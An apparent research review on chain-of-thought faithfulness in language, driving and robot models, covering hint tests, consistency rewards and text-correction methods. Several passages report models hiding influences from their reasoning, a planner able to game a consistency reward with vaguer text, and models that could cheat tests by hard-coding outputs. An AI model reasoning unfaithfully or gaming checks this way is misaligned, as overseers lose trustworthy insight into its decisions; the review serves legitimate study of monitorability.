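Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. One might expect this to make the reasoning matter more, since the model keeps whatever reasoning leads to success. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with a measure based on cutting the reasoning short:

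CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for "causal importance of reasoning". T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability the model gives its final answer after the first k of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. CIR is zero if pₖ stays the same throughout the reasoning, and high if the answer becomes likely only near the end. It would also be low if the first few words of a long text settled the answer, so a low CIR does not prove that all the reasoning was irrelevant.

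Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell during training on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. They also asked another model to infer the answer from the reasoning, with and without the question. On 17 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning on its own became less sufficient for inferring the answer.

This is probably because the model didn't need to reason on many of these puzzles. On puzzles where both measures ended low, a version trained to answer directly did about as well as the one trained with reasoning. On the others, training with reasoning gave an average advantage of 18 points. This pattern fits the argument from necessity.

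Reinforcement learning had similarly uneven effects on the maze models. The model trained with correct steps on mazes with scattered walls improved its accuracy on such mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The model trained on loop-free mazes gained about 10 points in accuracy, and its share stayed near 98%.

Imitation produced a more encouraging result. On eight puzzles where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model to copy a stronger model's reasoning, without its final answers, before the usual reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, CIR ended at around 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them. Accuracy also improved, and even two examples raised CIR somewhat. They had asked the stronger model to explain each step as if teaching a student, so its text showed intermediate results that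 the learner could use.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

Researchers can cut or edit a model's reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. Hint tests check whether the reasoning omits something that affected the answer. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. For example, a model might first answer A, then switch to C after reading that a professor favours C. If the model then justifies C purely from the laws of physics, its reasoning has left out the likely cause of the change.

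*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models with downloadable weights. They switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

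The kind of hint also made a large difference.

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| An automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. For the main results, a language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. A looser method, which accepted certain keywords, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for expert opinions from 53.9% to 97.3%. The models therefore nearly always mentioned the expert, but the judge often classified this as a mere mention. Young did not check either method against human labels.

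The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. We can't tell from these two rates whether R1 or reasoning models in general became more faithful.

Some answer changes may also be unrelated to the hint. An unsure model may change its answer when any part of the prompt changes, and with four choices it will sometimes pick the suggested one by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model originally answered correctly, and hints that point to a wrong answer.

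Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are usually short, so they would leave out much of the reasoning anyway.

Models trained to reason seem to have an advantage. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three of them were much more reliable than ordinary language models at describing cues that influenced their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting any cues, and still found some in both kinds of model.

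The newest models are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a review of what AI companies publish, found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results, but they use different methods.

### From text tasks to agents

Of these studies, the maze experiment is the closest to training an agent to copy actions, because its demonstrator is a solver and its output is a list of moves. Thought Cloning also trained new networks on a solver's plans. But the maze models receive the whole maze at the start and write the entire path at once. A robot or grid-world agent receives new observations as it acts, so it has more chances to detect errors in its text.

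Nobody seems to have trained a robot or driving model on rationales from unrelated scenes. The nearest evidence is the robot study in which estimated object positions changed erratically between similar images, and training on them lowered success by about 6 points. Those labels were a mix of right and wrong, much like the partly swapped maze data, which also reduced accuracy. The study doesn't show whether a robot would do well if all its rationales were irrelevant.

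The argument from necessity probably applies less often to agents' actions than to hard mathematics. Many robot policies perform nearly as well when they stop writing rationales, and driving models can often plan from the car's recent motion. Text is more likely to be necessary when it records something the agent can no longer see, such as a failed attempt to move a block.

Hint tests apply more directly to driving models. When Song and colleagues mirrored a car's motion history, the model planned the opposite manoeuvre, but its rationale still used the camera images to justify the original direction. The motion history had influenced the plan like a hint that the rationale did not mention. Training on rationales about lanes, traffic lights and nearby vehicles does little to teach a driving model to mention that influence, even if every fact in them is correct.

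## Training and selecting for agreement between reasoning and action

Most of the models described so far learned to write reasons and to act, but their training didn't reward them for making the two agree. *Position* (2026) argues for optimising language models for self-consistency, and proposes turning tests of faithful reasoning into training objectives. *WorkDrive* (2026), on driving through roadworks, argues that imitation can't ensure that a car's path matches the manoeuvre it declares, and adds a reward for matching. Foutter and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt of this kind for an agent that acts.

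### Better paths without better reasons

The researchers first examined whether reinforcement learning improves a driving model's reasoning along with its driving. They ran versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on the same 200 samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each matched the camera image. Separately, the researchers compared how far each version's path strayed from the human driver's, sideways and along the direction of travel.

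Sideways error fell most reliably where the annotator preferred the later model's reasoning, consistent with better reasoning leading to better paths. But the later model also tended to drive better where both explanations misdescribed the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the earlier model's reasoning. When the two explanations were similar, lengthwise error fell by about as much whether or not the reasoning fitted the scene.

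This suggests that much of the improvement in driving did not depend on the text, but the evidence is limited. The researchers divided 200 samples into six groups, some of them small. The later model could also have produced a better path by following the same reason more skilfully, since a sentence like "Nudge left around the parked van" doesn't specify how far or how sharply to steer.

### A strict definition of a faithful policy

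Foutter and colleagues divide the rationale into three steps: a scene description z₁, a justification z₂, and a manoeuvre z₃, which combines a speed label such as "yield" with a steering label such as "lane keeping". An ordinary policy can consult the image o at every step. In a strictly faithful one, each step depends only on the step before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

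In an edit test, the definition also requires the car to turn right when a researcher changes "lane keeping" to "turn right". The image must have no separate influence on the path that could return the car to its lane. If the researcher changes the justification instead, the edit may affect the path only by changing the manoeuvre.

No practical driver could meet this standard. Foutter and colleagues use 7 speed labels and 11 steering labels, which make 77 combinations, and the equation allows only one distribution of paths for each. A car keeping its lane would have to draw its path from the same distribution on a left-hand bend as on a right-hand bend. Their own planner can still use the image when it generates its path.

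Because they can't readily train for this property directly, they replace it with five checks on the finished text and path:

1. The scene description fits the image.
2. The justification follows from the scene description.
3. The manoeuvre fits the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path does what the justification describes.

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five checks. The fifth catches cases where the path fits the manoeuvre label but not the reason given for the manoeuvre.

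Foutter and colleagues prove that a strictly faithful policy would always pass, so passing is necessary for strict faithfulness. Their proof assumes that each step follows from the last when the words have their ordinary meanings. A car that always swerved left after writing "right", for example, would satisfy the equation but fail the fourth check.

Passing these checks is not enough, because none of them involves changing the text to see what happens. The camera-driven car in the junction example would pass every check that applies to it.

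### Pinocchio, a critic used as a reward

To apply the checks during training, the researchers built Pinocchio, a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates the probability that an output passes each check. They trained it on 40,000 examples, drawn equally from four sources: reasoning that Gemini wrote for recorded human driving, outputs from their planner after imitation learning, examples with one part swapped in from another scene, and examples in which Gemini inserted a contradiction.

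Gemini 3.1 Pro also supplied the labels. On a sample of 100 outputs, it agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87–95% of the cases that had one. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy on new examples ranged from 78% for the second check to 94% for the third. The labels for the second check may not match its definition, because Gemini's instructions were to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the written scene description. A justification unrelated to the planner's own description could therefore pass.

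The planner's reward during reinforcement learning has three equally weighted parts:

reward = −(displacement error in metres) + Σ log P(check passed) + format score

Because of the logarithm, one clear failure brings a large penalty. If Pinocchio assigns each of the five checks a probability of 0.9, they contribute −0.5 in total. If one of those probabilities falls to 0.01, the total is −5.0. That drop penalizes the planner as much as another 4.5 metres of average error.

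The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. They also trained versions with other rewards from the same starting point. The table shows each version's error on six-second paths and the share of its outputs that Gemini judged to pass all five checks.

| What the reward emphasised | Displacement error | Passed all five checks |
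|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning and driving, as judged by a general model | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 m | 61.4% |
| Text that makes the planner's own path more probable | 5.55 m | 25.0% |
| A path that is more probable after its own text than after text for another manoeuvre | 4.20 m | 43.9% |

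Adding Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points over rewarding accuracy alone, but increased average error by about 15 centimetres. The general model's judgements produced about 14 of those 18 points, so most of the gain didn't require a specialised critic. Pinocchio did better on the two checks that concern the path. With Pinocchio, the path carried out the declared manoeuvre in 82.5% of cases, against 78.3% with the general model, and did what the justification described in 71.1%, against 64.8%. The general model did better on the two checks that concern the scene.

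Gemini both scored these results and supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio, so some of the improvement may reflect how Gemini in particular tends to judge. Scoring by a new panel of human judges would be a better test.

### Five scenes against three

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to each image, such as a fire in the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text identified the hazard and proposed a sensible response, whether the path changed in a sensible direction, and whether the proposed response and the path change fitted each other and the hazard.

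The researchers report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Planner | Text responded properly | Path responded properly | Both responded and fitted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trained with the general judge | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Trained for accurate paths | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

In the last column, the planner trained with Pinocchio scored 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. This is a difference of two scenes, which could easily be chance, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. All four planners failed in more than 90% of the scenes. None had trained on AI-generated images, so they might respond better to real hazards.

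The counts also suggest that the path of the planner trained with Pinocchio does not depend only on its text. The path responded properly in 21 scenes and the text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded properly to a hazard that the text did not properly address. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, since Gemini gave partial credit for that and the table counts only full marks. The simplest explanation is still that the image affected the path directly, which the strict definition does not allow.

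### Consistent text or a different computation

A planner can increase its agreement by changing either its path or its text. *WorkDrive* computes a reward by multiplying a score for correct formatting by a score for how well the declared manoeuvre matches the curve of the path. If the text declares a left turn but the path goes straight, the model can earn this reward by turning left or by declaring that it will go straight. Only turning left makes the path follow the text. In the junction example, both cars would already receive the full reward for agreement, so further training on that reward would not push the camera-driven car to start using its sentence.

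A planner can also pass the fifth check by writing vaguely, because Gemini's instructions for labelling it treat a justification as consistent if it makes no specific claim about how the car will move. The planner could therefore improve its score by replacing "brake for the cyclist" with "proceed with care". Foutter and colleagues penalise inaccurate paths, which limits how far the planner can change its driving to match its text, but they do not report whether the text became less specific.

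The last two rows of their results table show how different consistency and dependence can be. Both rewards favour text that affects the path, and the final one is close to an edit test used as a training signal. Yet neither did noticeably better on the five checks than rewarding accurate paths, and one did worse than imitation alone. These rewards may have made the planner depend more on its text without making the text more consistent, or they may simply not have worked. The researchers did not run edit tests on the trained planners, so we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether Pinocchio's planner uses its text more than the others do.

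NVIDIA had met a related problem with Alpamayo. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward with separate parts for the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the driving path, and the quality of the path. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the reasoning scored higher, but the paths became less accurate and matched the reasoning less often.

A consistency reward addresses that mismatch, but it applies to a version of the path that the language model writes as tokens. A separate action expert produces the path the car drives, so any gain in consistency has to carry over from the token path to the driven one. In edit tests on Alpamayo-1.5, the text had some influence on the driven path, but much less than the camera input did.

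Chembu and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 points lower on their causal questions than a general model with the same backbone. They suggest that the consistency reward, which favors a match between text and path, probably contributed. They base this on only three models trained with reinforcement learning, which also differed in other ways.

Experiments on language models give another reason to distrust an improvement on a single measure. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to prefer reasoning that scored well on a chosen faithfulness test. Four of the tests altered the reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Training for one of these four improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and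 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with an average of 36 expected by chance.

Gains carried over to other tests more reliably from a test that makes the model unlearn the facts behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. Training models to do better on this test improved their scores on other tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions.

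Developers can also restrict how a model learns without changing its reward. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) stopped a language model's answer from attending to the question during training updates, so that learning had to go through the reasoning. In a gentler version, the answer could still draw on the question, but training did not strengthen that direct link. They used arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, correct 75% of the time, and programming tasks that a model could cheat on by hard-coding the expected outputs. With these restrictions, the models' reasoning revealed such shortcuts more openly.

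*CASE* (2026) goes further and blocks the direct path from instruction to answer at inference. A self-driving car would lose information about the shape of the road if its action step had no access to camera input, so the less strict version seems better suited to agents.

### Training on explanations of what might have happened

Other developers try to improve the reasoning by training on counterfactual explanations, such as "if the van had not pulled out, there would have been no accident". *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* tests this on five vision-language models, each fine-tuned on accident videos to report whether an accident had occurred, describe the scene, and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. A second version of each model also wrote a counterfactual explanation before choosing.

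Training on explanations made the models more cautious. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of correct decisions rose from 21.7% to 45.7% in scenes where the car should stop, and fell from 59.3% to 45.1% in scenes where it should keep its speed. In ordinary driving videos without accidents, the model trained on explanations chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time, compared with 25% for the other version. Reinforcement learning did not remove this difference.

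Counterfactual training barely changed how much the model attended to the objects that caused the accidents. When it made its decision, its visual attention overlapped with those objects by 17.5% with the training and 17.4% without it. This suggests that the explanations did not teach the model to recognise causes, although attention is only indirect evidence. A masking test supports the same conclusion. Erasing the cause of the accident changed the model's decision 52.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% for erasing an irrelevant object.

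Added text did change the decisions, whether or not it mentioned danger. Inserting text about a hazard into ordinary videos raised the rate of unnecessary stopping and slowing from 69.0% to 72.3%. Inserting safety-neutral text raised it more, to 78.8%.

This kind of caution can look like better driving on a benchmark. In a separate test on a driving dataset, counterfactual training reduced how often predicted paths moved at least half a metre sideways, from 6.6% to 1.9%. In scenes where the human driver had moved that far sideways, the share fell from 18.9% to 5.6%. Most recorded driving is straight ahead, so a model that rarely steers can have a low average error. The researchers suggest that this may explain some of the gains others have reported from counterfactual reasoning.

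### Choosing an action that fits the plan

A developer can also enforce agreement while the agent is running, without retraining it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for a simulated robot arm. The policy writes a plan, lists what it has done, and names the next subtask, such as picking up the soup. The text was usually right on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the arm's movements. In one case, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

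For each subtask, the method works in three steps:

1. The policy proposes ten different sequences of movements.
2. Ten copies of the simulator carry them out to predict the result of each.
3. GPT-4o compares images of the starting scene and each result with the written subtask, and the robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The table shows success rates after training on LIBERO-100, a large set of simulated tasks. The policy in the last column neither writes plans nor selects among sequences.

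| Test | Plans and selection | Plans only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97% | 89% | 85% |
| Reworded instructions | 95% | 86% | 73% |
| New camera angle and background | 45% | 25% | 28% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 53% | 38% | 16% |

Selection helps only if at least one of the ten sequences is good. When the policy had trained on just ten tasks, its success rate on new combinations was 18% without selection and 16% with it.

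Wu and colleagues' method makes the text affect the robot's actions even if the policy itself ignores the text. Suppose the camera-driven car at the junction proposed both stopping and driving on, and a selector chose whichever matched its sentence. The combined system would act on the sentence even when it was wrong. The method guarantees at most that the robot attempts the subtask it has named, and provides no evidence about why the policy chose that subtask.

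It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the written plan. A comparison system that chose among movements using a learned estimate of future success scored only 16% on the new combinations, so not every kind of selection works. But the researchers did not have GPT-4o judge the results against the original instruction alone, so we can't separate the value of the plan from the value of a capable judge that sees each outcome in advance.

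Such foresight is hard to obtain outside a simulator, because a real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. Each GPT-4o query took 7–10 seconds, but the queries ran in the background and steps averaged 0.35 seconds.

### Correcting the text before the action

Wu and colleagues assume that the plan is right and look for an action to match. Karnik and colleagues instead correct the text and let the policy choose its own action. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate model to estimate, as the policy writes, whether the finished reasoning will be correct. Reasoning counts as correct if Claude Opus 5 judges that it describes the scene accurately and proposes a suitable action.

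If that estimate falls below a threshold, TRUST scores the policy's ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × exp[β × (its score − the average score)]

For driving, β is 15, so if one token scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 20. The policy's weights stay the same and only its text changes directly, so any change in how the car drives must come from the new text. This makes the method a large edit test with useful edits.

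On Alpamayo-1.5, TRUST raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the incorrect texts and introduced errors into 5.6% of the correct ones. Under a second, stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share rose from 67.8% to 79.5% on a sample of 100 scenes.

The researchers then let the model drive 888 simulated clips and focused on 300 hard ones, in which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded human path. Correction reduced the number of these clips with a collision from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). Choosing the best of four complete texts, which takes about as long, left the number at 46.

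Across all the clips, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, which was not statistically significant. Since the hard clips had 14 fewer collisions, the other 588 must have had about six more. The benefit on the hard clips may also be exaggerated, because the researchers selected clips where one uncorrected run had gone badly, and a second run might have gone better by luck even without correction. Repeating the uncorrected runs would show how much of the gain comes from this selection.

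The car's braking is better evidence that the text had an effect. On the hard clips, TRUST increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066. The total loss of speed after such statements nearly tripled, so the car slowed about 27% more per statement. It also exceeded the human driver's speed by less, an average of 2.27 m/s, down from 2.57 m/s.

TRUST corrected DeepThinkVLA's text too, but the robot arm did no better. The share of correct claims about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices from 68.8% to 85.9%. Over 1,509 attempts, task success went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The new text turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so it did affect the movements. The gripper moved as the text stated in 14.0% of cases, up from 9.0%.

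Correcting the text therefore helps only if the policy follows what the text means. A policy like DeepThinkVLA might benefit more from selecting among its actions, which doesn't require the policy to follow its own plan. Speed is also an obstacle for a car. TRUST made Alpamayo-1.5 about 81% slower, at roughly 2.3 seconds per decision on a powerful data-centre chip.
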